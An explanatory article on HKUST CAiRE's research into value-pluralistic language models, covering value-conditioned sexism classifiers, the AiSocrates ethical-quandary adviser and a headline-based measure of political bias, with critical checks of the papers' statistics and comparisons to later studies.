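# HKUST CAiRE's research on political bias and ethical reasoning in language models

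## Who did this research, and why did they want models to handle more than one set of values?

Between 2021 and 2024, a group of researchers at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology (HKUST) studied how language models handle questions on which people's values differ. Large language models (LLMs), which run chatbots such as ChatGPT, are programs trained on large amounts of text to continue or answer text. People ask these programs moral and political questions as readily as factual ones, and many moral and political questions have no answer that would satisfy everyone who might ask. The group built AiSocrates, a system that answers ethical quandaries from several principles, and trained classifiers that judge a text by whatever value the user states. It also developed a way to measure political bias in both the content and the wording of a model's text.

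The group belonged to HKUST's Center for Artificial Intelligence Research (CAiRE). CAiRE says it draws on all four of the university's schools and that its programme includes policy, governance and ethics teaching as well as engineering. Asia Research News reported at the launch that the founding director was Pascale Fung, an engineer who works on speech and conversational AI. She held the post from 2018 to 2024. Yejin Bang, a doctoral student at the centre, was joint first author of the classifier paper and first author of the paper on political bias.

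Fung has since moved into industry, though she keeps her chair at HKUST. According to her web page in March 2026, she is co-founder and chief research and innovation officer of AMI Labs, and was previously senior director of AI research at Meta. AMI is AI researcher Yann LeCun's Paris start-up, which raised a billion dollars in its first funding round, according to Bloomberg Law's *Yann LeCun's New AI Startup Raises $1 Billion in Seed Funding*. According to Bang's personal page in February 2026, she was still a PhD candidate at CAiRE, had completed an internship at Meta's Paris laboratory and was looking for a full-time job.

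Other people are continuing the centre's work on values. As of October 2026, Janet Hsiao and Masaru Yarime co-direct CAiRE's *AI Ethics and Governance Lab*, whose stated mission is to develop AI in a way that respects the range of human values across cultures. In *Democratizing value alignment*, one of the lab's publications, Huang, Papyshev and Wong (2025) argue that current methods let too few people control a model's values and that users should have more control.

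### Whose values?

Aligning an AI system with human values means making it behave as those values require. In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, Gabriel (2020) divided this task into a technical part, encoding values or principles in a system so that it reliably acts on them, and a normative part, deciding which values or principles, if any, to encode. Disagreement between people is a problem for the normative part, so engineers could solve the technical part completely and still build a system that imposes one group's morality on everyone else. *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026) points out that the usual definition of alignment leaves open what or whose values are the target.

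One way to handle the disagreement is to average over it. Fung's September 2023 slides, *Human Value Alignment and Generative AI*, use the question-answering system Delphi as the example. Delphi's builders trained it on 1.7 million human judgements of everyday situations. Critics objected that such a system risks giving an "average" moral judgement, and one skewed towards certain regions and races.

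The HKUST group instead chose value pluralism and wanted models that could work with many sets of values rather than one built-in set. *Enabling Classifiers to Make Judgements Explicitly Aligned with Human Values* (Bang, Yu and colleagues, 2022) starts from the observation that most societies now agree that sexism is wrong, but individuals and cultures still differ over what counts as sexist, and the definition has shifted over time. Fung's slides illustrate this with the sentence "Women should be protected by Men". The sentence is sexist under a value of non-discrimination, which requires equal treatment of women and men, but not under chivalry, which requires courtesy only from men towards women. Fung called chivalry a form of benign sexism that many cultures accept. An ordinary sexism classifier has to choose one judgement, and its users cannot see why it chose it, because the definition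 it applies is implicit in the labels of its training data.

The group moved the definition of a value out of the model. Someone writes the value as a sentence in ordinary language, and the model judges a text against it. Bang and colleagues believe that society, ethicists and social scientists should decide what the values are, so that engineers do not fix them in code or training data. Fung made the same recommendation a year later, adding that a separate module of values would make it easier for computer scientists to work with philosophers, and that its contents would have to change over time.

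Governments have already written such lists, and Fung compared two of them. The eight Chinese principles for AI begin with harmony and friendship. The seven European requirements include transparency, which is not a separate item on the Chinese list. Both lists include fairness and privacy. But neither would settle the dispute over the chivalrous sentence, because people on both sides believe in fairness. Someone has to write much more specific values for a classifier to use.

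The proposal also assumes that the technical and normative halves of the alignment problem can be separated. Gabriel had called a strong version of this assumption the "simple thesis", which holds that designers can solve the technical problem first and then load whatever values they like. Gabriel doubted it because reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error to maximise a numerical reward, resembles utilitarianism, which tells people to maximise happiness. It is much less clear how to make such a system respect rights, which forbid certain acts even when they would increase total happiness. The method of building a system may therefore limit the values it can hold, so designers must work to make it open to many values. A later review, *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* (2025), makes the related point that separating the normative from the technical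 keeps a paper's scope manageable but obscures how the two interact.

### The classifier experiment

Bang and colleagues, some of them at Meta AI, tested the idea on one narrow task, judging whether a text is sexist. Their model receives a text and a value, then labels the text sexist, non-sexist, or not applicable if the value has nothing to do with the text.

The texts came from an existing collection that sorts sexist material into categories such as role stereotyping, pay gap and mansplaining. For each of 19 categories, the researchers wrote one value under which the material is sexist and one counter-value under which it is acceptable. For role stereotyping, the value is that men and women are equally capable in any role, and the counter-value is that biological differences make certain roles more appropriate for women.

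No training data existed for this task, so the researchers generated it with OPT-175B, a language model with 175 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). Each prompt contained an instruction, a value and five example texts, drawn at random from ten that people had labelled, and OPT-175B continued the list. After removing duplicates and texts shorter than three words, the researchers kept up to 200 texts per category. They paired each text once with its category's value, under the label "sexist", and once with the counter-value, under the label "non-sexist". For the third label, they paired texts with values from other categories. They then used the resulting 10,722 examples to fine-tune (further train) three much smaller models, ALBERT, RoBERTa and BART, which have 12 to 125 million parameters.

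The test used the original texts and the same pairing rule, which produced 17,720 items divided equally among the three labels. The researchers scored the models by weighted F1. For each label, precision (P) is how often the model is right when it uses that label, and recall (R) is the share of items with that label that the model labels correctly. F1 is their harmonic mean, 2PR/(P + R), which is low if either is low. Weighted F1 is the average of the labels' F1 scores, weighted by how often each label occurs.

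| Method | Weighted F1, values seen in training | Weighted F1, unseen values |
|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 33.5 | not reported |
| OPT-175B, prompted directly with examples | 54.8 | 30.2 |
| Small models, human-labelled examples only (best) | 55.2 | 46.0 |
| Small models, examples multiplied by inserting and swapping words (best) | 58.8 | 42.4 |
| Value-aligned ALBERT | 70.8 | 53.1 |
| Value-aligned RoBERTa | 73.8 | 56.6 |
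| Value-aligned BART | 74.4 | 55.9 |

The small models did far better than the large model that generated their training data. The abstract gives the gain as "at least 15.56%", but this is inaccurate, because 15.56 percentage points is the best value-aligned model's lead over the best baseline. ALBERT, the weakest of the three value-aligned models, leads by about 12 points.

It is unclear how much the models understood, because the design leaves a shortcut open. A model that has seen all 38 values can memorise which 19 lead to "sexist" and which 19 to "non-sexist", and then only needs to decide whether the text and the value share a topic. The third label forces it to read the text, but not to work out what the value implies. Nobody judged, text by text, whether the counter-value would excuse the material, because the label followed from the category by rule.

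The right-hand column matters more because the design is meant to let society supply the values later. For that test, the researchers withheld three randomly chosen categories from training, and the best score fell to 56.6, with an accuracy of 58%. This is well above the baselines, and directly prompted OPT-175B did no better than guessing. But the classifier was still wrong about two times in five, so it was not reliable on values supplied later.

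Results also varied by category, partly with the quality of the texts OPT-175B had generated. BART scored above 90 on pay gap but much lower on internalized sexism, meaning sexism that women themselves express. People who checked samples of the generated texts judged 69% of those on pay gap to be both relevant and sexist, compared with 25% of those on internalized sexism. BART's score fell from 74.4 to 66.5 when the training texts came from a version of OPT with 1.3 billion parameters. The values may have come from outside the system, but the classifier learned them from a language model's examples, so what it learned depended on how that model applied them.

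### A classifier that accepts any value

A tool that judges by whatever value it receives will also serve people whose values are sexist. One of the 38 sentences reads "Women need to be physically punished for certain misbehavior, such as adultery", and given that sentence, the tool is meant to label texts about domestic violence "non-sexist". The danger extends to chatbots. In announcing a talk in NYU's *Value Alignment and Superalignment in AI* (2025), JinYeong Bak cited research on how fitting a model to personal values can amplify harmful behaviour.

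In their ethics statement, Bang and colleagues acknowledged that some of the values conflict with those of contemporary society. They said they meant to account for different perspectives across cultures and religions, and were not recommending tolerance of sexism. Under their scheme, society and its experts would decide which values to use.

This is why the experiment includes unpleasant values, since using only values everyone likes could not show that the verdict follows the value. The design also requires a website that wants to permit chivalrous remarks to write that rule down, where others can read it and object, whereas a conventional classifier's labels would hide the same choice. But this protects people only if whoever runs the classifier has to publish the rule, and the statement names no value that the system should refuse and no body with the authority to refuse it.

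Choosing which values to list is itself a value judgement, as the paper's own list shows. The researchers wrote all 38 sentences by hand, which is reasonable in a first trial but is what they say engineers should not do. Some of their choices are debatable. The counter-value for attribute stereotyping, which is meant to make stereotypes acceptable, is that women and men behave differently because of how they have been raised and educated. Many feminists would agree with that and still call the stereotypes sexist. The counter-value on motherhood combines the claims that motherhood is honourable and that a woman should be a mother, so neither sentence fits a person who holds only the first. Each category also has only one position for and one against, which leaves out everybody in between.

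Gabriel had seen the same thing happen with methods that learn values from human behaviour, where the question of what to align with "simply returns in different guises", as a question about whose behaviour to include. In the HKUST design, it becomes the question of who writes the sentences. The separation is useful because it lets people other than engineers take part in that decision, but they still have to make it.

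### Mapping values, and steering by them

The group's later work shifted from giving models values to identifying the values they already express. Cahyawijaya, Chen and colleagues, including Bang and Fung, introduced a tool called UniVaR in *High-Dimension Human Value Representation in Large Language Models* (2024). They collected 87 values from established surveys and theories, generated thousands of questions to elicit those values, and put the questions to 15 models in 25 languages. They then translated the answers into English and trained a network to place answers close together if they came from the same model in the same language, and far apart otherwise.

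Given a new answer, UniVaR identified which of 127 model-and-language pairs had produced it about 20% of the time, compared with 4% for the best general-purpose sentence embedding (a list of numbers representing a sentence's meaning) and under 1% for chance. UniVaR's accuracy fell below 3% on questions that do not involve values, which suggests that it picks up more than writing style. On the resulting map, answers in Chinese, Japanese and Korean lie near one another, as do those in German, French and Spanish. When asked about vaccination, ChatGPT stressed freedom of choice in English and social responsibility in Chinese.

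That last result matters for value pluralism because it means a model can have different values for different users without anybody having chosen them. However, Cahyawijaya and colleagues assumed from the start that each model has distinct values in each language and trained the network to find the differences, so their map cannot independently prove that assumption. The map also includes no people. *Do LLMs Have Values?* (2026) adds this human comparison by placing models in a space built from World Values Survey respondents' answers, but it reduces values to ten dimensions.

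By 2026 other researchers were steering models between values with little more than a sentence in the prompt. In *VALUEFLOW*, Kim, Hyeon and colleagues (2026) asked ten models to respond as a person who strongly values, slightly values, slightly rejects or strongly rejects a given principle. Like Bang and colleagues, they stated the value in plain words in the input, but their models wrote answers instead of classifying existing text. *VALUEFLOW* also differs in varying the strength of each value and in taking its 32 values from four existing theories. A judge model scores each answer by ranking it among reference texts of known strength, which was steadier than asking for a number directly.

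Grok-4, Gemma-3, Gemini-2.5 and GLM-4 moved a long way both toward and away from target values, while Phi-4 and Claude-4 hardly moved against values such as benevolence, even when told to reject them strongly. Newer models have since replaced most of these, so the ranking is dated, but the spread suggests that how far a model's values can be shifted depends on its earlier training. Combining values was harder still. When Kim and colleagues set five targets at once, the one marked strongest tended to dominate, and the values a model was supposed to reject mostly weakened but did not reverse.

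Kim and colleagues warn that this kind of steering could amplify harmful ideologies, the same objection that the 2022 classifier faced. A model that resists being turned against benevolence has a safeguard that the classifier lacked. However, the model's developer decides which values are protected, and users with different values have no say.

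## Can a model answer an ethical quandary from several sides?

### Delphi and its critics

An ethical quandary is a situation in which it is hard to decide what is right, often because accepted principles conflict. In the trolley problem, the standard example, someone must decide whether to kill one person to save five from a runaway trolley. Delphi, the system trained on people's moral judgements, answers "No". In *Towards Answering Open-ended Ethical Quandary Questions*, Bang, Lee and colleagues (2022) objected to this kind of answer because it depends on the principle behind it. Anyone who holds that killing is never acceptable will say no, while a utilitarian will say yes because five lives outweigh one.

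Delphi's verdicts change with context, as Jiang, Hwang and colleagues showed in *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment* (2025). It judges that killing a bear is wrong, killing one to save a child is okay, and killing one to please a child is wrong. But soon after the Allen Institute for AI put Delphi online in October 2021, visitors got racist, sexist and pro-genocidal verdicts from it, according to Carnegie Council's *Money Can't Buy You Morality*. A disclaimer appeared on the website within days.

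Talat, Blix and colleagues (2021), in *A Word on Machine Ethics*, thought Delphi had a deeper problem than bad outputs. Giving users a verdict on any situation they type in amounts to telling them what ought to happen, even though Delphi's builders presented it as a description of what people believe. Its training also treats the typical opinion as the correct one. Averaging a crowd's guesses of an ox's weight works because the ox has a true weight that anyone can check, but a majority's moral view can be wrong. Talat and colleagues gave the example of prejudice against Roma, which most people share in some parts of Europe.

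They added that societies revise their morals through argument, as they did over slavery, and that nobody can argue with an average or hold it to account. The crowdworkers who supplied the judgements have no control over Delphi's new verdicts. *On the Machine Learning of Ethical Judgments from Natural Language* (Talat, Blix and colleagues, 2022) called any such system "unsafe at any accuracy", so better training data would not have met its objection.

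Bang and colleagues accepted the objection to one-sided verdicts. Talat and colleagues also wanted engineers to make machines safe in the way a seat belt is safe, without any grasp of ethics. AiSocrates, which the HKUST group built in response, only partly does what they wanted, because it leaves the decision to the reader but still generates moral arguments.

### A Socratic adviser

The idea of such an adviser came from philosophers. Bang and colleagues cite Savulescu and Maslen, Giubilini and Savulescu, and Lara and Deckers, who between 2015 and 2020 proposed using AI to point out considerations that people overlook because of their biases. The person then adjusts their principles and judgements until they fit together, a process philosophers call reflective equilibrium, and makes the decision themselves. Bang and colleagues compare this to how philosophers today read Socrates, as a challenge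 rather than an infallible guide.

Earlier programs came closer to reproducing a single expert's judgement. *Moral disagreement and the limits of AI value alignment* describes MedEthEx, which a medical ethicist trained by rating possible responses to a case against four duties and choosing the right one. MedEthEx could not learn from two trainers who disagreed, so it could only approximate the one who trained it. A user may not notice whose ethics such a program applies, and *Limitations of Computational Morality* warns that unstated ethical assumptions can guide people's judgement without their awareness. AiSocrates, like the group's classifiers, starts from a principle written as a sentence, which a reader can see and reject.

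### How AiSocrates works

The input is a description of a situation, usually a paragraph or more, followed by a question. AiSocrates first collects principles that might apply. It retrieves the ten most relevant from a set of 300,000 rules of thumb, generates others with two language models, and adds principles that the researchers wrote based on Western and Eastern ethical theories.

The 300,000 rules come from two datasets, Social Chemistry and Moral Stories, which also supplied most of Delphi's training data. Both rely heavily on a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. Talat and colleagues had pointed out that the annotators of Delphi's source datasets were overwhelmingly white and American, where their backgrounds were recorded. AiSocrates draws many of its perspectives from the same group without averaging their opinions, but the group is a narrow base for a system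 meant to represent different values.

Two models then score each principle for relevance. Sentence-BERT compares the sentence embeddings of the principle and the quandary. T0, a language model, is given both texts and asked whether the principle is relevant, and the score depends on the probability it assigns to the word "yes". AiSocrates discards principles below a threshold and keeps at most three, without checking that they disagree with each other.

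The answers come from Jurassic-1 Jumbo, a model with 178 billion parameters, through few-shot prompting, which means showing a model a few worked examples in its input instead of retraining it. Here there were two examples, both from a newspaper advice column. The columnist had not stated any principles, so the researchers had to work out which principle lay behind each answer. If A₁ and A₂ are the passages written from the first two principles, the model samples them in order:

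A₁ from P(A₁ | prompt 1, two examples)

A₂ from P(A₂ | prompt 2, A₁, prompt 1, two examples)

If there is a third passage, the model generates it from everything before it. AiSocrates then joins the passages into one answer. Bang and colleagues hoped that giving the model its earlier passages would make the answer more coherent. However, A₁ doesn't depend on the later passages, because the model writes it before seeing the second principle and never revises it.

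A person can choose the principles by hand instead of using the automatic selector. Bang and colleagues regarded this as a safety measure because it lets a human control which principles the model argues from. They ran the fully automatic version to find out how much a model could do, and did not intend anyone to deploy it.

### A blind comparison with a columnist

The researchers collected 1,295 questions and answers from The Ethicist, a *New York Times* column in which readers describe their moral problems, and set aside 130 for testing. For each of these, annotators saw the columnist's answer and AiSocrates's answer, labelled A and B at random, and said which addressed the problem from multiple perspectives, which was more coherent and which gave sound reasoning. They could also choose both or neither.

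AiSocrates met the multiple-perspectives criterion in 62.3% of cases, compared with 66.9% for the columnist. Only 43.1% of AiSocrates's answers were coherent, while 64.6% were justified. Of the coherent answers, 91% were also justified. The paper reports that 55% of the incoherent answers were justified, but the overall justification rate implies about 45%.

Bang and colleagues found no statistically significant difference in multiple perspectives and called the performance comparable. A sample of 130 cannot support so strong a conclusion. If we treat the two sets of answers as independent, the 95% margin of error on the gap is

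1.96 × √(0.623 × 0.377/130 + 0.669 × 0.331/130) ≈ 0.116,

or about 12 percentage points either way. In fact the answers came in pairs, and the published percentages imply that annotators credited only AiSocrates in 30 cases, only the columnist in 36, both in 51 and neither in 13. Taking the pairing into account still gives a margin of about 12 points. The columnist could be more than 15 points ahead, or several points behind.

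The labels may not have hidden the source of each answer very well either. Every multi-principle answer printed in the paper's appendix contains a phrase such as "from a different perspective", which an annotator looking for several perspectives would almost certainly notice, whether or not a different perspective followed.

The researchers also tried automatic scores, which compare a generated answer with the columnist's. ROUGE-2 counts shared two-word sequences, and SacreBLEU counts shared short sequences of words. BERTScore uses a language model to compare meanings, so an answer can score well even if its wording differs from the columnist's. The table shows how often annotators found multiple perspectives in answers that scored well below or well above the average on each measure.

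| Score | Low-scoring answers | High-scoring answers |
|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-2 | 62.5% | 67.6% |
| SacreBLEU | 61.5% | 56.0% |
| BERTScore | 51.4% | 69.8% |

Only the BERTScore difference was reported as significant, and the SacreBLEU difference was in the opposite direction. Word overlap is a poor measure here because a good answer based on a different principle will share few phrases with the columnist's. One answer on whether to give students extra credit for attending a conference scored almost zero on ROUGE-2, although it fit the context and offered two views. BERTScore depends less on exact wording, but it also gives higher scores to answers that resemble a single columnist's, which is an odd target for a system meant to add perspectives.

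### Two answers that went wrong

For the trolley problem, people chose two principles, that killing is never acceptable and that the best action achieves the greatest good for the greatest number. The passage based on the first principle correctly opens with "No, one death can never be justified", but its only supporting argument is that we cannot predict outcomes with certainty. That argument is about consequences, so it would be irrelevant to somebody who thinks killing is wrong whatever the consequences.

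The utilitarian passage is worse. Its suggestion that we should "rail against the trolley" to save all five avoids the choice, and the words "we certainly don't agree with it" reject the view it is supposed to present. The idea that sacrificing one life for five might be worthwhile appears only at the end, after a confused condition about there not being "enough people to save".

The vaccine case concerns a hospital administrator who worked from home and qualified for an early Covid-19 vaccine ahead of most people at similar risk. One of the supplied principles was to put your own interest above the collective interest. Jurassic-1's answer approves of taking the vaccine, but calls it unethical "to be selfish and refuse it" and recommends vaccination as a way to protect others. The model had evidently learned from advice columns not to praise selfishness, and this outweighed the instruction.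 The other principle, that it is ethical to accept what you are entitled to, also led to an answer in favor of taking the vaccine. Neither answer mentions that somebody at higher risk might need the dose sooner, which is the obvious reason to wait.

The model defended Covid-19 lockdowns when given the principle that a smaller sacrifice is justifiable for the greater good, and opposed them when given the principle that individual freedom comes first. Bang and colleagues report that answers followed the supplied principle most of the time but tended to drift from it as they got longer.

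### Does this amount to deliberation?

Deliberation requires someone to weigh considerations against each other, and AiSocrates leaves that to the reader. It sets the considerations side by side, and no passage has to respond to the one before it, so the reader also has to find where they disagree. Leaving this work to the reader is defensible if the aim is to prompt reflection, but AiSocrates, unlike Socrates, asks no questions. *Large language model attributes and perceived moral agency of artificial moral advisors* describes the intended process as reflective dialogue and critical questioning, which a single block of text cannot provide. The HKUST experiment also never measured whether readers thought further or made better decisions, so the main benefit that the philosophers promised remained untested.

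Some quandaries have only one defensible side. A reader of The Ethicist saw a colleague secretly film under a woman's skirt and wondered whether to report him. AiSocrates selected three principles, all of which weighed against the colleague, and its answer twice introduced "a different point of view" only to condemn him again. The uniformity was appropriate here, because an argument for keeping quiet would have done the reader a disservice. Bang and colleagues accept that some questions merit only one responsible answer, and the columnist also offered a single perspective about a third of the time. A score that always rewards more perspectives is a poor measure of good advice because it would penalise such answers.

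Automatic selection can also produce an unhelpful principle. When a teacher asked whether to raise the grade of a student who would otherwise lose her benefits, one of the selected principles was "teachers should raise grades". This restates one of the possible answers without giving the teacher a reason to accept it.

Bang and colleagues acknowledged that, as with the classifiers, someone could deliberately supply a harmful principle and get a harmful result. They also found medical and legal statements in the output, even when people had chosen the principles, and warned that errors in these could injure readers or lead them to break the law. They attached a caution to every answer saying that an AI algorithm had generated it, and proposed that users should be responsible for what they do with an answer, though perhaps not for the answer itself.

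That leaves nobody clearly responsible for the answer, which was one of the complaints against Delphi. Having a person choose the principle helps somewhat, because they have at least chosen the starting point. But this control can be weak, as in the vaccine case, where the model was given the self-interest principle and did not argue from self-interest.

### What newer models can do

Later models write far more fluent advice, and several studies have again compared it with The Ethicist's. In *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice*, Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch (2026) used 20 dilemmas published after GPT-4's release, so that the model could not have seen the columnist's answers. They gave GPT-4 one sample of the columnist's writing so that it could match his style, and hid the source of the advice from 187 participants, who included MBA students and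 a panel of academics and clergy.

On a seven-point scale of usefulness, GPT-4's advice scored 0.11 points higher than the columnist's, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.26 to 0.48. This is much better evidence of parity than the 2022 result, because the interval rules out a large advantage for the columnist. When participants had to choose, they preferred GPT-4's advice 57% of the time. The experts preferred it 55.5% of the time, but only 11 of them took part in that comparison, so the result could easily be due to chance. Meincke and colleagues also report that Dillion, Mondal and colleagues found a preference for GPT-4o over The Ethicist, although that model's training data may have included some of the columns.

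These studies measure how useful people find the advice, which may depend heavily on how it is presented. In *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test*, Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues (2024) asked 299 US adults to rate moral evaluations without telling them the source, and the participants rated GPT-4's higher than those by university students. A published reply, *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs*, attributes the preference to style. Meincke and colleagues matched the columnist's style, which reduces this problem but does not eliminate persuasive phrasing.

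People are also less willing to take moral advice from a machine when they know it is one. In a second experiment with 642 people, Meincke and colleagues found that participants preferred AI advice in 27.4% of dilemmas before seeing any, 46.8% after reading labelled advice from GPT-4 and a human columnist, and 53.7% when the advice was unlabelled. The first increase is hard to interpret because the wording of the question also changed. The effect of the labels is clearer, and it suggests that AiSocrates's caution would have made some readers trust it less. In four dilemmas, reading the advice made people less likely to choose the AI. The columnist had given clear directions in those cases, while GPT-4 had been more abstract. This is a problem for a Socratic adviser that withholds a verdict on principle.

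Delphi's builders have kept its single verdict but now use explicit principles in reaching it. Jiang and colleagues report that Delphi matches crowdworkers' judgements on new examples 92.8% of the time, compared with 79.5% for GPT-4. But closer agreement with crowdworkers does not answer Talat and colleagues' criticism. Jiang and colleagues also tested Delphi on whether 213 kinds of people have 38 human rights. It failed in 1.3% of cases overall, but in about 6% for socioeconomic groups such as poor and homeless people. Extra training data on social justice reduced the overall rate to 0.7%.

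A hybrid version combines Delphi's predictions with ten written moral principles and looks for the judgement that best satisfies the logical constraints between them. Jiang and colleagues present this as a step towards reflective equilibrium, the process that the Socratic adviser was meant to encourage, but their system does the reconciling without the user's involvement.

*MoReBench* (2025) addresses the problem with word-overlap scores by grading responses against criteria for good reasoning instead of a reference answer. Fifty-three people with expertise in moral philosophy wrote 23,018 criteria for 1,000 dilemmas. A criterion might require a response to notice an affected person or explain a trade-off. To check that the criteria did not favour one conclusion, experts wrote strong arguments for opposite conclusions on 30 dilemmas. The two sets of arguments had average scores of 0.53 and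 0.55, with no significant difference. It therefore seems possible to grade moral reasoning without first deciding which conclusion is right.

The researchers applied the criteria to the reasoning that 14 models produced before their final answers, or to summaries of it where the developer kept the full text private. On average, the models met 81% of the criteria about avoiding harmful advice, but only 48% of those about weighing considerations logically. (The paper's text gives the latter figure as 41.5%, but its results for the individual models average 47.9%.) Gemini-2.5-Pro met 27% of the weighing criteria, and the best model, Qwen3-235B, met 65%. The ranking partly rewards length, because longer reasoning has more chances to meet a criterion. Newer models have also replaced most of those tested. Still, the results show that many models weighed considerations poorly three years after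 AiSocrates, which left that task to its readers.

A companion set of 150 dilemmas is closest to the AiSocrates task because it requires models to reason from a named moral theory. The models averaged 65.9% on Kant's ethics of duty and 64.8% on utilitarianism, but 58.0% on Aristotle's virtue ethics and 56.7% on Gauthier's contractarianism, which derives morality from bargains between self-interested people. Individual models scored from 27% to 72% on contractarianism. A user who asks for several perspectives may therefore get a competent Kantian argument and a poor contractarian one, and conclude that contractarianism is the weaker theory.

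## How did the group measure political bias in what a model says and how it says it?

The group first tried to measure political bias in chatbots. At the time, developers mostly had chatbots change the subject when politics came up, which was safe but evasive and made the chatbots less engaging. *Assessing Political Prudence of Open-domain Chatbots* (Bang, Lee and colleagues, 2021) proposed a set of scores for how safely and impartially a chatbot handles political subjects. The researchers used the scores to analyse several chatbots, and described the work as a first step towards a politically safe chatbot.

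The group designed its 2024 measure to show which side a model takes on each issue and how it presents that issue. The measure drew on two earlier projects about bias in journalism.

*NeuS* (Lee, Bang and colleagues, 2022) trained a model to turn left-wing, centrist and right-wing reports of the same event into one neutral summary. *Mitigating Framing Bias with Polarity Minimization Loss* (Bang, Lee and Fung, 2023) added a second training task, in which the model produced the right-wing article from the left-wing one and the reverse. This reduced the summaries' score for emotionally charged wording from 2.53 to 1.78.

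Both papers divide framing bias into two kinds. Informational bias comes from the choice of facts. When Donald Trump held back military aid to Ukraine, for example, a right-leaning outlet's headline added the administration's claim that it was worried about corruption. Lexical bias comes from the choice of words, as when one outlet called the man behind a shooting in Portland a "suspect" and another called him a "gunman". The 2024 paper tests model-written text for both kinds.

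### Why headlines instead of questionnaires?

Most earlier researchers had given models political questionnaires written for people. In a popular one, the Political Compass Test, respondents say whether they agree with 62 propositions, such as "all authority should be questioned". Their answers place them on two axes, an economic one from left to right and a social one from libertarian to authoritarian.

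Bang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Political Bias in Large Language Models*, thought a single position on a political axis was too coarse a measure, because a model may be liberal on reproductive rights and conservative on the death penalty. A questionnaire also reveals little about how bias reaches users, who often read what a model writes but rarely ask it to answer multiple-choice questions.

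At about the same time, *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?* (Röttger, Hofmann et al., 2024) showed that the questionnaire answers were also unreliable. The test has no neutral option, and ten of the twelve earlier studies that used it on models had told them to pick an answer. Without that instruction, three of the four GPT models tested never picked one. In a sample of replies that gave no answer, drawn from all ten models in the study, the model stressed that it could not express an opinion in 95% of cases and argued for both sides in 63%.

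Röttger and colleagues then asked GPT-3.5 and Mistral 7B to take a clear stance in free text, such as a blog post. Of the 62 propositions, GPT-3.5 mostly disagreed with 19 that it had mostly agreed with in the multiple-choice format, and Mistral with 23. Neither model switched from mostly disagreeing to mostly agreeing on any proposition. The researchers recommended testing how political values appear in a model's writing instead of asking the model what its values are.

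Even when the models answered in free text, small changes to the prompt reversed GPT-3.5's stance on 13 propositions and Mistral's on 10. One remedy is to use many more prompts. According to *MillStone* (2025), Röttger and colleagues later generated 2.49 million open-response prompts, using issues and templates from collections of real chats, to study bias in eight models.

Bang and colleagues chose news headlines as their form of free text because Lee and colleagues had found in *NeuS* that an article's title was a good indicator of the framing in the rest of it. That finding came from comparing articles from outlets with different leanings. A headline has to select what matters most in a story and sets its tone, so bias should be easy to see there. Headlines are also short enough to generate and compare by the thousand. The same method could be applied to whole articles or opinion pieces,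 but the 2024 results cover only headlines.

### The set-up

The researchers selected ten polarising issues: reproductive rights, immigration, gun control, same-sex marriage, the death penalty, climate change, drug price regulation, public education, healthcare reform and social media regulation. They added four events: Black Lives Matter, the Hong Kong protests, the war between Russia and Ukraine, and the dispute over the Liancourt Rocks, islets that both South Korea and Japan claim.

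The group tested eleven open models, whose weights anyone can download, with 6 to 40 billion parameters. The models came from the Llama 2, Vicuna, Yi, Falcon, Solar, Mistral and Jais families, and all had been trained to chat or follow instructions. Most were trained mainly on English text, but Yi was also trained on Chinese and Jais on Arabic.

The ordinary prompt asks for ten news headlines about a topic and does not suggest a side. The researchers collected 1,000 headlines per topic from each model, or 14,000 per model and 154,000 in all. They analysed the framing of all 14 topics but measured stance, meaning the side a text takes, only on the ten issues. They did not measure stance on the four events because people can take many positions on them, and the researchers did not want to impose two sides of their own choosing.

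### Measuring stance with anchors

Bang and colleagues had no program that could read a set of headlines and measure which side they took and how strongly. They estimated both indirectly, by comparing a model's ordinary headlines with two deliberately one-sided sets that they called anchors.

The researchers have the same model generate the anchors by repeating the ordinary prompt with a label for one side added, such as "Pro same-sex marriage", and then again with the opposite label. The resulting headlines are blunt, such as "Same-Sex Couples Finally Have the Freedom to Marry" for the pro side and "Same-Sex Marriage Undermines the Sanctity of Marriage" for the anti side.

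The labels define what counts as support on each issue. For gun control, the "anti-gun" headlines are the supporting anchor and the "pro-gun" headlines are the opposing anchor. For climate change, the two sides are "climate change advocate" and "climate change denier". Supporting the death penalty is the conservative position, so support doesn't always mean the liberal side.

Sentence-BERT, which AiSocrates also used to match principles to quandaries, converts every headline into a sentence embedding. The measure then compares embeddings by cosine similarity, which depends on the angle between two lists of numbers, a and b:

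sim(a, b) = (a · b) / (‖a‖ × ‖b‖)

The cosine similarity of two vectors is 1 if they point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. Headlines with similar meanings should have a high similarity even if they share few words.

For each ordinary headline yₖ, the measure finds the most similar pro anchor, pₖ, and the most similar anti anchor, oₖ. Using the nearest anchor means that it can match a headline about a court ruling with a one-sided headline about a court ruling, and not with one about religion. It then averages the similarities over all n headlines:

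d(pro) = −(1/n) × Σₖ sim(yₖ, pₖ)

d(anti) = −(1/n) × Σₖ sim(yₖ, oₖ)

The minus signs turn similarity into distance, so the side with the lower d is the one that the headlines resemble more. The strength of the stance is the absolute difference between the two:

‖s‖ = |d(pro) − d(anti)|

Here is an invented example with only three headlines.

| Invented headline | Similarity to nearest pro anchor | Similarity to nearest anti anchor |
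|---|---|---|
| First | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| Second | 0.70 | 0.65 |
| Third | 0.75 | 0.55 |
| Average | 0.75 | 0.60 |

In this case d(pro) is −0.75 and d(anti) is −0.60, so the strength is 0.15. The headlines are closer to the pro anchors, so their score in the paper would be 15% in support. This percentage is the difference in similarity multiplied by 100. It does not mean that 15% of the headlines were supportive, or that the model was 15% more supportive than a neutral one.

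### When does a model count as neutral?

In this scheme, a model is neutral on an issue if its ordinary headlines are, on average, equally close to both anchors. Averages almost never match exactly, so the researchers label a model neutral if its pro and anti similarities do not differ significantly at the 0.01 level. At that level, a difference counts only if chance alone would produce one at least as large less than 1% of the time.

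The label therefore depends on the number of headlines as well as the size of the gap. In the invented example, the three differences are 0.20, 0.05 and 0.20. A paired t-test, a standard test for such data, gives a p-value of about 0.10, so the model would be labelled neutral despite a 15% gap. With 1,000 headlines and the same spread, a gap of less than one percentage point could be significant. A model can have a stance by this definition and still lean only slightly, so readers need the score as well as the label.

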